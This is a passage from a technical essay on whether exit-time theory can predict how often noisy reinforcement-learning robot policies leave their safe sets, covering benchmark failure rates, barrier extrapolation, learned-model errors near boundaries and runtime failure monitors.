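| Point robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 7.75% | 8.09% | 8.10% |
| Point robot, TRPO | 12.28% | 12.13% | 11.81% |
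| Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.87% | 3.10% | 2.96% |

The failure rate was higher with 10% noise than with no added noise for four policies and lower for the other four. It rose by an average of 0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.16. The largest increase, 0.85 points for the PPO car, was 1.5 times its standard error. Two more batches of that car's episodes without added noise had failure rates of 19.92% and 20.13%, so much of the apparent increase could be chance.

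Nearly all of these failures therefore came from policies that fail even without added noise. In its noise-free test, the PPO car failed only by exceeding the cost limit, and its training had not penalised that cost. The choice of algorithm affected the failure rate far more than the noise did. For a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit, the failure rate without added noise ranged from 0.81% with TRPO-Lagrangian to 99.88% with ordinary TRPO.

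The definition of failure also makes these tests insensitive to single unlucky draws. Exit theory predicts the first crossing of a boundary, but these robots could break a safety rule and continue until their total cost exceeded 100. Independent noise tends to average out over that total.

Adding noise even appeared to make one policy acceptable. GS and colleagues accept a policy if they can show, at a chosen confidence level, that its failure rate is at most 5%. Without added noise, the upper limit on the TRPO-Lagrangian car's failure rate was 5.10%, so it failed this test. With 5% and 10% noise, the upper limits were 4.93% and 4.84%, so it passed, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

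Other disturbances had much larger effects. Gaussian noise of 5% on the PPO car's observations raised its failure rate to 74.5%, mainly because the car stopped completing its task; the share of episodes over the cost limit fell from 19.5% to 14.6%. Raising the friction from 75% to 125% of normal increased the failure rate from 18.3% to 21.6%, and delaying the car's actions by five steps reduced it to 12.4%. When a test also includes these changes, its total failure rate is a poor measure of the effect of exploration noise.

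Action noise matters more when a single fall ends the episode. *Critic Regularized Regression* (2020) compared trained policies with and without sampling noise. The noise made little difference in simple tasks such as swinging up a pole, but a large difference for simulated humanoids, whose episodes ended when they fell. The comparison used average reward, which does not show how many extra falls the noise caused.

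Other experiments have tested more noise levels, but often without counting failures. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) ran pretrained policies at ten levels of Gaussian noise from 0 to 0.3, with 800 episodes per level, and recorded average performance rather than failures. Even if no episode at a given level had failed, 800 episodes would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below 0.4%. The robustness tests in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also add Gaussian noise to the actions of saved policies, then clip the total command. If a policy already commands full power, clipping removes half of the noise, so the nominal noise level overstates the noise that reaches the robot.

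### Is the logarithm of the failure rate linear in 1/s²?

If the failure rate follows C·exp(−a/s²) with C roughly constant, plotting its logarithm against 1/s² gives a straight line with slope −a. Testing this requires at least three noise levels that each cause enough failures to count. The table shows how narrow the useful range of noise levels is for the toy drone, using the continuous model and 10,000 one-minute flights at each level.

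| s (m/s) | 1/s² | Mean exit time | Expected failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 8 minutes | 1,170 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 38 minutes | 257 |
| 0.8 | 1.56 | 5.9 hours | 28 |
| 0.7 | 2.04 | 6.7 days | 1 |

A line through the first and third rows gives a = 6.7, close to the true value of 7.2. They differ because the prefactor also depends on the noise. At 0.7 m/s the test would probably produce too few failures to be useful, even with as many episodes as GS and colleagues ran. Anyone who chooses noise levels without first estimating the barrier can easily miss the useful range.

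A robot-arm experiment in *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) has enough noise levels for a rough check. In Tool-Hang, a simulated arm has to assemble a small frame and hang a tool on it. The policy predicts an action directly, and the experimenters add Gaussian noise of a fixed scale, multiplied by a constant. Success rates on the first attempt were:

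| Noise multiplier | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 81.00% | 78.88% | 76.88% | 79.38% | 78.75% | 54.88% |

If the 19% of attempts that fail without noise would also fail with it, the extra failure rate per attempt is −ln(success/81.00%), which is 0.389 at a multiplier of 2 and 0.028 at 1. From 2 to 1, the logarithm of this rate falls by 2.63 while 1/s² rises by 0.75, so a is 3.5. At a multiplier of 0.5, 1/s² is 4, and the line predicts about one extra failure in 1.3 million attempts, compared with about one in 50 observed.

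This does not refute the exponential law. All the success rates with noise are multiples of 0.125%, which suggests 800 attempts per setting and a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Only the success rate at a multiplier of 2 is clearly below the noise-free rate. The other four could reflect a small extra failure rate or none, which leaves too few clear points to test whether the results follow a line.

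Subtracting the noise-free failures is also questionable. At every noise level tested, the policy succeeded at least once within eight attempts. If each set of eight attempts shared a starting state, even the lowest noise sometimes prevented failures that would have happened without it. Subtraction then undercounts the failures that noise caused, because the failures it prevented offset them. A failed Tool-Hang attempt may also be only a missed hook, so these figures are weak evidence of how often dangerous exits occur.

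Even perfect data can give a curve when the obstacle layout varies between episodes, because each layout has its own barrier. Suppose the failure probability per episode is exp(−10/s²) in 99% of layouts and exp(−2/s²) in the rest, where s is the noise level in arbitrary units. Tests at s = 3 and s = 2 would give failure rates of 33% and 8.7%. A straight line through their logarithms, plotted against 1/s², would predict a rate of 0.006% at s = 1. The correct rate is 0.14%, about 22 times higher, because the few dangerous layouts cause almost all failures at low noise.

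### Falls counted during training

Failures recorded during training reflect both exploration noise and changes in the policy. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) counted falls while three simulated robots learned to move: a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, a four-legged robot called Ant and a model of the Unitree Go1 robot dog. The learning policy drew its actions from a Gaussian distribution. When a robot left a cautious safe region, a ready-made recovery controller took over and steered it back towards standing. Over ten training runs per robot, HalfCheetah fell 255 times less often with this method than with ordinary PPO, Ant 43 times less often and the Go1 21 times less often.

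The reduction suggests that most of the PPO falls began in states from which a better controller could still have recovered. In the terms used earlier, these states were viable but outside the learner's basin of attraction. On Ant, 8.7% of the recovery controller's interventions still ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah. A benchmark that counted every departure from the cautious region as a violation would report far more failures than one that counted only falls.

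Repeating such training at several noise levels would still not give a clean test of exit theory. The learning policy already draws its actions at random, so added noise is only part of the total randomness, and each noise level produces a different policy.

Noise can also damage the policy instead of pushing the robot out of its safe set. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes further training of a large robot policy that already worked. After 200 rounds with exploration noise of 0.25, three training runs had success rates of 31.6%, 47.2% and 51.0%. Two runs with noise of 0.15 reached 55.9% and 46.3%. With so few runs, and such large differences between runs at the same noise level, these results don't show how the outcome depends on noise. When a controller adjusted the noise, all three runs stayed close to the baseline.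 A calculation based on the original policy's barrier would miss this kind of failure, because training has changed the policy by the time the robot fails.

Some exploration does not rely on random draws. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a real remote-controlled race car at 60 commands a second, starting from a policy and a model learned from recorded drives. Their method requires a new policy to be predicted safe under several plausible models of the car, and encourages it to visit situations where the models disagree. A simpler version that used only the average safety prediction lost more kinetic energy in collisions, averaged over three runs. These collisions come from errors in the assumed drift, so one could not predict them from the noise intensity. Kinetic energy lost measures damage better than a count of collisions, but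 it does not give an exit rate.

### Why early failures don't test the theory

A newly initialised policy usually has no stable motion to return to. A legged robot running it falls even without noise, so there is no basin around an upright gait and no barrier to cross. A basin appears as the policy improves, but at first it may be so small that ordinary noise pushes the robot out within one or two settling times. The small-noise formulas don't apply to such quick exits, and frequent policy updates make the mismatch worse.

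Early failures can also make up most of a training run's total. Suppose a robot falls once every 50 steps during its first 100,000 steps, and once per million steps during the next ten million. It falls about 2,000 times at first and ten times afterwards, so the total depends almost entirely on how quickly it learned to stand. To estimate the final policy's exit rate, an engineer has to freeze that policy and run it for much longer than its settling time.

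Random exploration in a grid world may never enter the small-noise regime. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta, 2024), a learner had to avoid a moving obstacle on a 15-by-15 grid and chose a random action 20% of the time during 2,000 training episodes. Lowering that percentage is like pushing the simulated walking robot less often. If one wrong move causes a collision, halving the percentage only roughly halves the collisions.

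Once a policy is safe enough for the theory to apply, failures are too rare to learn from easily. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. Their learner estimates the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is a discount factor below one. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the upper bound on this estimate's relative error grows as the policy becomes safer. To address this, they add a second policy that deliberately seeks violations. It collects half of the samples whenever more than 95% of recent states look safe, and the learner then corrects for the altered sampling.

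The method produced fewer violations than its competitors on Safety-Gymnasium. But it classifies a state as safe if the estimate is at most 0.1. If γ is 0.99, a policy that failed at random once every 890 steps on average would meet that threshold. The threshold may work well for training, but meeting it does not show that a policy fails only once in a million steps.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have calculated the barrier for an exploring policy on a standard safe-exploration benchmark and compared the predicted exit rate with counted failures. The nearest work covers parts of the problem. *Controlling mean exit time of stochastic dynamical systems* (2022) uses a quasipotential and a neural network to control exit times, but does so for a standard mathematical model with two stable points. Kaypak and colleagues bound the probability that a learning system leaves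 a safe set within a fixed number of steps, and their bound does not require the barrier. Bedi and colleagues analyze exit times for a policy's parameters, not for a robot's position.

The good agreement for trapped beads supports Kramers' formula where experimenters know the noise and can measure the energy landscape. It doesn't show that an engineer can calculate a neural-network controller's barrier accurately enough to predict its failures. The flat failure rates in Safety-Gymnasium don't count against the theory, since a high enough barrier would also produce them.

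A decisive test would need a policy that rarely fails without noise. The best candidate that GS and colleagues tested is the TRPO-Lagrangian policy for the four-legged robot, which failed in 0.81% of episodes. Even with this policy, detecting an increase of 0.1 percentage points at two standard errors would take about 68,000 episodes with noise and as many without it. Using the same starts and layouts with and without noise could reduce that number. The experimenter would also need to calculate the barrier before counting the failures, so that the results could prove the prediction wrong.

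## Does knowing the noise make catastrophic actions predictable?

Someone who knows a policy's noise might want to predict four things about its failures: how often they happen, where on the boundary, by what path and at what moment. For the toy drone at s = 1 m/s, the frequency is easy to calculate from the drift, the limit and ε alone, and the drone leaves its safe set every 482 seconds on average. The path is also easy to predict, since the drone's distance from the set point most likely grows by a factor of e every second. The drone is equally likely to leave at either of the two limits, so the place can't be predicted better than chance. The moment is unpredictable for nearly the whole flight, because waiting times are memoryless.

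The place of exit can be even harder to predict. Berglund explains that when an unstable cycle of the drift bounds the basin, the distribution of exit points rotates around the cycle as the noise shrinks, by an angle proportional to log ε, and never converges. An engineer who identified the likely exit points at one noise level would therefore monitor the wrong part of the boundary at another.

### Warnings once an exit is under way

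The final excursion is short. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2013) compares the wait for an excursion with its duration in a system like the toy drone. The wait for a deviation of size L grows like exp(L²/σ²), where σ measures the noise, but the duration grows only like log(L/σ). For the drone at s = 1 m/s, the excursion takes about 1.3 of the 482 seconds.

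*On the length of one-dimensional reactive paths* (Cérou, Guyader and colleagues, 2012) derives the full distribution of the time a particle takes to cross from one valley to the next. At low noise, the crossing takes log(1/ε)/|λ| plus a random amount whose distribution doesn't depend on ε, where λ is the curvature at the top of the pass. In the paper's example, |λ| is 1 and the barrier is 0.25. Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 lengthens the crossing by 2.3 time units, while the exponential factor in the waiting time before a crossing grows by a factor of about six billion.

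A monitor therefore has to decide early in the excursion whether the drone will turn back. The relevant quantity is the committor, q(x), which is the probability that a drone at x reaches the limit L before it next returns to the set point. In one dimension, with U for the potential,

q(x) = ∫₀ˣ exp(U(y)/ε) dy / ∫₀ᴸ exp(U(y)/ε) dy.

For the toy drone at s = 1 m/s, this gives:

| Distance from the set point | Chance of reaching the limit before returning | Time left on the most likely path |
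| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 m | 3% | 0.4 s |
| 0.50 m | 14% | 0.2 s |
| 0.57 m | 53% | 0.05 s |

An alarm at 0.40 m would go off about every 15 seconds and be right once in 32 times. An alarm at 0.57 m would be right about half the time, but would leave only one control step to react. *Committor Functions for Climate Phenomena at the Predictability Margin* (2021) similarly found that the probability of strong El Niño events is predictable from some states of the climate model but not from others.

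Crash logs make such alarms look more reliable than they are. Ecologists have proposed rising variance and rising autocorrelation as signs of an approaching collapse. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a system with a single resting point, picked out the runs that happened to stray far from it, and found that both indicators tended to rise beforehand, even though the system itself had not changed. Their earlier paper, *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), traces the mistake to selecting the extreme cases first and looking for signs afterwards. An engineer who reviewed only the toy drone's crashes would find a steady outward drift before each one, but would miss the 31 similar excursions that ended safely for every crash.

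### The argument for predicting the rate

The case for predicting the rate, as well as the likely place and path, rests on four premises:

1. The designer knows the distribution of the noise.
2. The designer knows the drift along the most likely exit path.
3. The policy stays fixed for much longer than its settling time.
4. The noise is small compared with the barrier.

If all four conditions hold, along with the regularity conditions given earlier, the exit theorems can be used to predict how often the policy leaves the safe region. The disagreement is about whether those four conditions hold for a real learned controller.

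The designer knows the noise that the code generates, but wind and sensor error add randomness that nobody programmed. The best solution is to measure the total noise. If the drift is linear, the variance of the position in a flight log is enough to estimate the exponent, H/ε. At s = 0.6 m/s, the toy drone has H/ε = 20 and stays in the safe region for 3.1 years on average. Fifty-three minutes of flight are enough to estimate the variance with a standard error of 2.5%, which gives the exponent to within about 0.5 and the mean exit time to within a factor of 1.65.

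That test takes very little effort for such a rare event, but it works only if the total noise is Gaussian far into its tail. A gust strong enough to cause an exit on its own might come once a month. It would almost certainly not appear in the log, and it would barely change the variance if it did.

### What an error in the barrier costs

An error of δ in the barrier multiplies the estimated exit time by exp(δ/ε). With a barrier of 0.5, a 10% error changes the time by a factor of 1.65 at ε = 0.1, 7.4 at ε = 0.025, and 55 at ε = 0.0125. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of seven is accurate enough to distinguish a drone that fails every hour from one that fails every century, but not to confirm that a fleet meets a target with a factor of two to spare.

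Errors in estimated value act in the same way through the temperature α. If a value network overrates a dangerous action by 1, an exact Boltzmann sampler at α = 0.5 chooses it about 7.4 times as often as it would with correct values. However, the designer can still calculate how often the sampler will choose any given action, because its choices depend on the network's values and the designer can read those, but the designer may not know which actions are dangerous.

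Errors in the drift matter only in certain places. Let η be the push that the noise supplies along the most likely exit path, and δb the difference between the true drift and the modelled one. For small errors, the barrier changes by

δH ≈ −½∫ η·δb dt,

taken along that path. A model can therefore be wrong over most of the state space and still give the right exit rate. It can also be accurate almost everywhere and give a badly wrong one. If a model of the toy drone overstates the inward pull by 0.05 m/s all the way out, it overstates the barrier by 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. At s = 0.6 m/s, that makes the predicted exit time 28 times too long.

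### Why learned models are weakest near the boundary

The toy drone's barrier grows with the square of the distance, so half of it comes from beyond 0.42 m. At s = 0.6 m/s the drone spends about eight millionths of its time beyond that distance, so an hour's log of 72,000 steps contains, on average, half a sample from there. If a network is trained to minimise its average squared error on the log, errors in the drift in that region add almost nothing to the total, and training does little to correct them.

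Yin and Li (2025), in *Learning task-specific predictive models for scientific computing*, show that this problem comes from the training objective and not just from a shortage of data. In their example, the true drift is −a|x|, the data are spread evenly over [−1, 1], and the model must be a straight line. The line with the least squared error is flat, at −a/2. But the task is to predict a path that starts at 1 and never goes below 0, where the line −ax is exactly right. They prove that the model's largest error at the points a calculation visits controls the error of the result. Their remedy gives more weight to training samples near those points, which assumes that such samples exist. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) reaches a similar condition for failure probabilities: the learned model must be accurate near the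 failure boundary, and the sampling must cover the failure region.

Samples of the rare transitions are often missing. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) points out that the committor is most informative in the transition region, which ordinary motion rarely visits. The model in *Learning noisy phase transition dynamics from stochastic partial differential equations* (2026) was trained on mixtures that separate without crossing a barrier, so its training data contained no examples of the fluctuations that carry a mixture over one. In *AI Emulation of Stochastic Sudden Stratospheric Warming with Interpretable Latent Structure* (2026), an emulator of the polar vortex reproduced the general link between a high probability of collapse and a short lead time, but it underestimated the lead time in one region, where the data were too sparse for a firm comparison.

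In robotics, world models are networks that predict what a robot's cameras would see after a given action. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 60 pairs of nearby scenes between which a policy's true success rate changed sharply. In 95.2% of the comparisons, the world model understated the change. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20° cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%, but four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. The 95.2% probably exaggerates the bias, because the pairs were chosen for their large changes, which even a model with random errors would usually understate. Errors in the direction of the change are harder to explain this way. The best model for each type of scene change identified the scene with the lower success rate in only 59% to 76% of pairs,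 while repeating the reference simulation did so in at least 95%.

World models also tend to predict success. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered the actions in successful demonstrations, ran them to see which failed, and had a model evaluate the failures. It rated about 80% of 484 verified failures as likely successes. Further training on such altered demonstrations cut this share to between 30% and 43%, depending on the training run. In one training run, the share of real successes that the model rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%, so part of the gain came from predicting failure more often overall. Still, with the same number of failures, a model trained on altered demonstrations separated success from failure far better than one trained on the policy's own fresh failures.

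*DreamTrue* (2026) reports a more complete fix. Its baseline predicted successful endings for failed grasps, and training on alternative actions almost removed the overall bias. The average error in a policy's estimated success rate fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. An error of 7.1 points may be small enough to rank policies, but it is far too large to distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a million.

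*Action-Minimization Meets Generative Modeling* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Diffusion models of three small proteins were trained after removing 99% of the data points with a committor between 0.1 and 0.9, and minimising the path cost still produced paths through the expected transition states. So a model may find roughly the right path even with very little data along it. However, the experiment did not test the height of the barrier, where a small error causes a large error in the exit rate.

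An engineer can also collect the missing data on purpose. An exit by chance may take years, but the engineer can place the drone at 0.55 m, over a net, and record how hard the policy pulls it back. For a machine with many coordinates, the engineer would first calculate a likely exit path from the current model, then start test flights from points along it, refit the model and repeat. This is the best reply to the objection about the drift, but it fails if the true exit path lies where no version of the model predicts one, because the engineer would not test there.

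### Policies that change

Exploration noise is meant to help a policy learn, so the policy usually changes while the noise is on, and these changes can make an earlier estimate of the exit time inaccurate. For the toy drone at s = 0.6 m/s, the exit time stays within a factor of two of its earlier value only if an update changes the commanded velocity by no more than about 1 cm/s on average along the exit path. Ordinary training updates could easily exceed that.

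When training changes the policy, engineers can treat each version as a separate system. If the resting point has not moved, half the cost of the old exit path under the new policy is an upper limit on the new barrier, because the new lowest-cost path can't cost more than the old one. They can calculate this limit quickly, in one pass along the stored path. If it falls sharply, the new policy is more dangerous. If it doesn't fall, the new policy may still have opened a lower-cost route elsewhere, so engineers have to repeat the full search before relying on the policy. Policies that sample their actions after training has ended, such as a deployed diffusion policy, avoid this problem because their parameters no longer change.

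### From high noise to low noise

The small-noise assumption is less of a problem than it seems, because an engineer can count failures directly when the noise is large. Policies with little noise are harder to assess because they almost never fail. The natural approach is to measure their exit times at two higher noise levels and extrapolate down.

The worked example with drift −x and limits at ±1 provides a test because its exact exit times are known. They are 66.2 at ε = 0.1, 6,546 at ε = 0.05, and 98.8 million at ε = 0.025.

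| Formula fitted to the first two times | Fitted barrier (true value 0.5) | Predicted time at ε = 0.025 | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C·exp(H/ε) | 0.459 | 64.0 million | 35% too short |
| C·√ε·exp(H/ε) | 0.494 | 90.5 million | 8% too short |

The first formula ignores how the prefactor depends on the noise, and its predicted time is about a third too short. However, the prediction extrapolates across a factor of 15,000, and the error is on the cautious side. Including the √ε factor removes most of the error.

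Real tests would add statistical error. The logarithm of the predicted time is three times that of the second measurement minus twice that of the first, so extrapolation amplifies the measurement errors. With 100 exits at each level, the prediction has a relative error of about 36%, as large as the error from ignoring the prefactor. For the toy drone, these tests correspond to s = 1.2 and 0.85 m/s and take about eight days of flight in total. Their results can be used to predict the mean exit time at 0.6 m/s, which is 3.1 years.

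This success depends on the drone leaving the same way at every noise level. Suppose there is a second way out with a barrier of only 0.2, but so narrow that it accounts for 1% of exits at ε = 0.05. A test with 100 exits has a 37% chance of missing it. At ε = 0.025, the second route accounts for nearly three-quarters of exits, and the mean exit time drops from 98.8 million to about 26 million. At ε = 0.0125, the system fails about 300,000 times sooner than it would by the first route alone. When each route has a roughly constant prefactor, a hidden route can only make the true failure rate higher than the extrapolated one.

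Searching for failures with noisier, weaker versions of a policy has the same limitation. To illustrate when this search works, Uesato and colleagues use a failure probability that is the product of two factors, one for the situation and one for the policy. Exit probabilities at small noise do not factor this way. If two situations have barriers of 0.2 and 0.5 and similar prefactors, the first is 20 times as dangerous at ε = 0.1 and about 160,000 times as dangerous at ε = 0.025. Noisy tests can therefore rank the two situations correctly and still greatly understate the difference between them.

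### Runtime failure prediction

Runtime monitors are designed to predict whether the current run will fail, rather than the average failure rate. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor for diffusion and flow-matching policies that needs no examples of failure. FIPER computes two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the robot's recent observations are. The second is the entropy of many action sequences sampled from the policy at each decision, which is high when the samples are scattered instead of clustered around a few clear options. FIPER sets a threshold for each score using 10 to 50 successful runs and raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds.

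| Task | Failures caught | False alarms among successes | Time of alarm (share of maximum episode length) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 75% | 43% | 0.32 |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 84% | 38% | 0.28 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 98% | 56% | 0.32 |
| Folding a rope (real) | 100% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 100% | 7% | 0.27 |
| Average | 92% | 35% | 0.30 |

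Each real task had only 20 test runs. Stricter thresholds cut the average false-alarm rate to 16%, but they caught only 72% of failures, and caught them later, at 0.47 of the maximum length. An alarm at 0.30 leaves up to 70% of the allowed time before the deadline, but the robot may have already made the mistake, such as dropping something, because a run counts as failed if the robot does not finish in time.

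The false alarms would be a serious problem for a reliable policy. The policies in these tests failed often, for example in more than half of the stacking runs. If a policy failed only once in 1,000 episodes and the monitor performed equally well, the monitor would raise about 380 false alarms for each failure it caught.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes another approach, which checks for inconsistency between successive action plans and for a lack of progress on the task. Römer and colleagues tested the consistency check alone and found that it caught 52% of failures and raised false alarms in 17% of successful runs.

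Such monitors may detect unfamiliar situations rather than noise-driven exits. Most of FIPER's test runs used altered scenes, with blocks of a different size or a rope in a new position. FIPER responds to more than novelty, since both of its scores were higher on average in failed runs in familiar scenes than in successful runs in altered ones. But Römer and colleagues did not separate failures caused by an unlucky noise draw from those that would have happened anyway.

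FIPER would be nearly useless on the toy drone. The policy's noise has the same spread everywhere, so the entropy of its possible actions is no higher during an exit than at the set point. The drone leaves because of the particular draws it executes, which don't affect the entropy. The unfamiliarity score might rise at 0.4 or 0.5 m, but FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high. It has a better chance with a policy whose action entropy rises before it fails, for example when the policy could take either of two ways around an obstacle. But if the entropy was also often high in the successful runs used for calibration, the threshold will be higher and the monitor will miss more failures.

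Failures caused by exploration noise can be predicted more directly, because the controller generates the random numbers itself. It can draw them in advance, simulate their effect and replace any draw that would carry the drone past its limit. For the toy drone, the controller needs to simulate only one step ahead, because the drift at the limit points inward. For a drone with momentum, it must simulate far enough ahead for the drone to stop. This check requires predicting position to within a few centimetres over a second or two, which is much easier than computing a barrier accurate to a fraction of ε. Replacing draws slightly changes the distribution of the noise, and it doesn't protect against gusts of wind, which the controller can't draw in advance.
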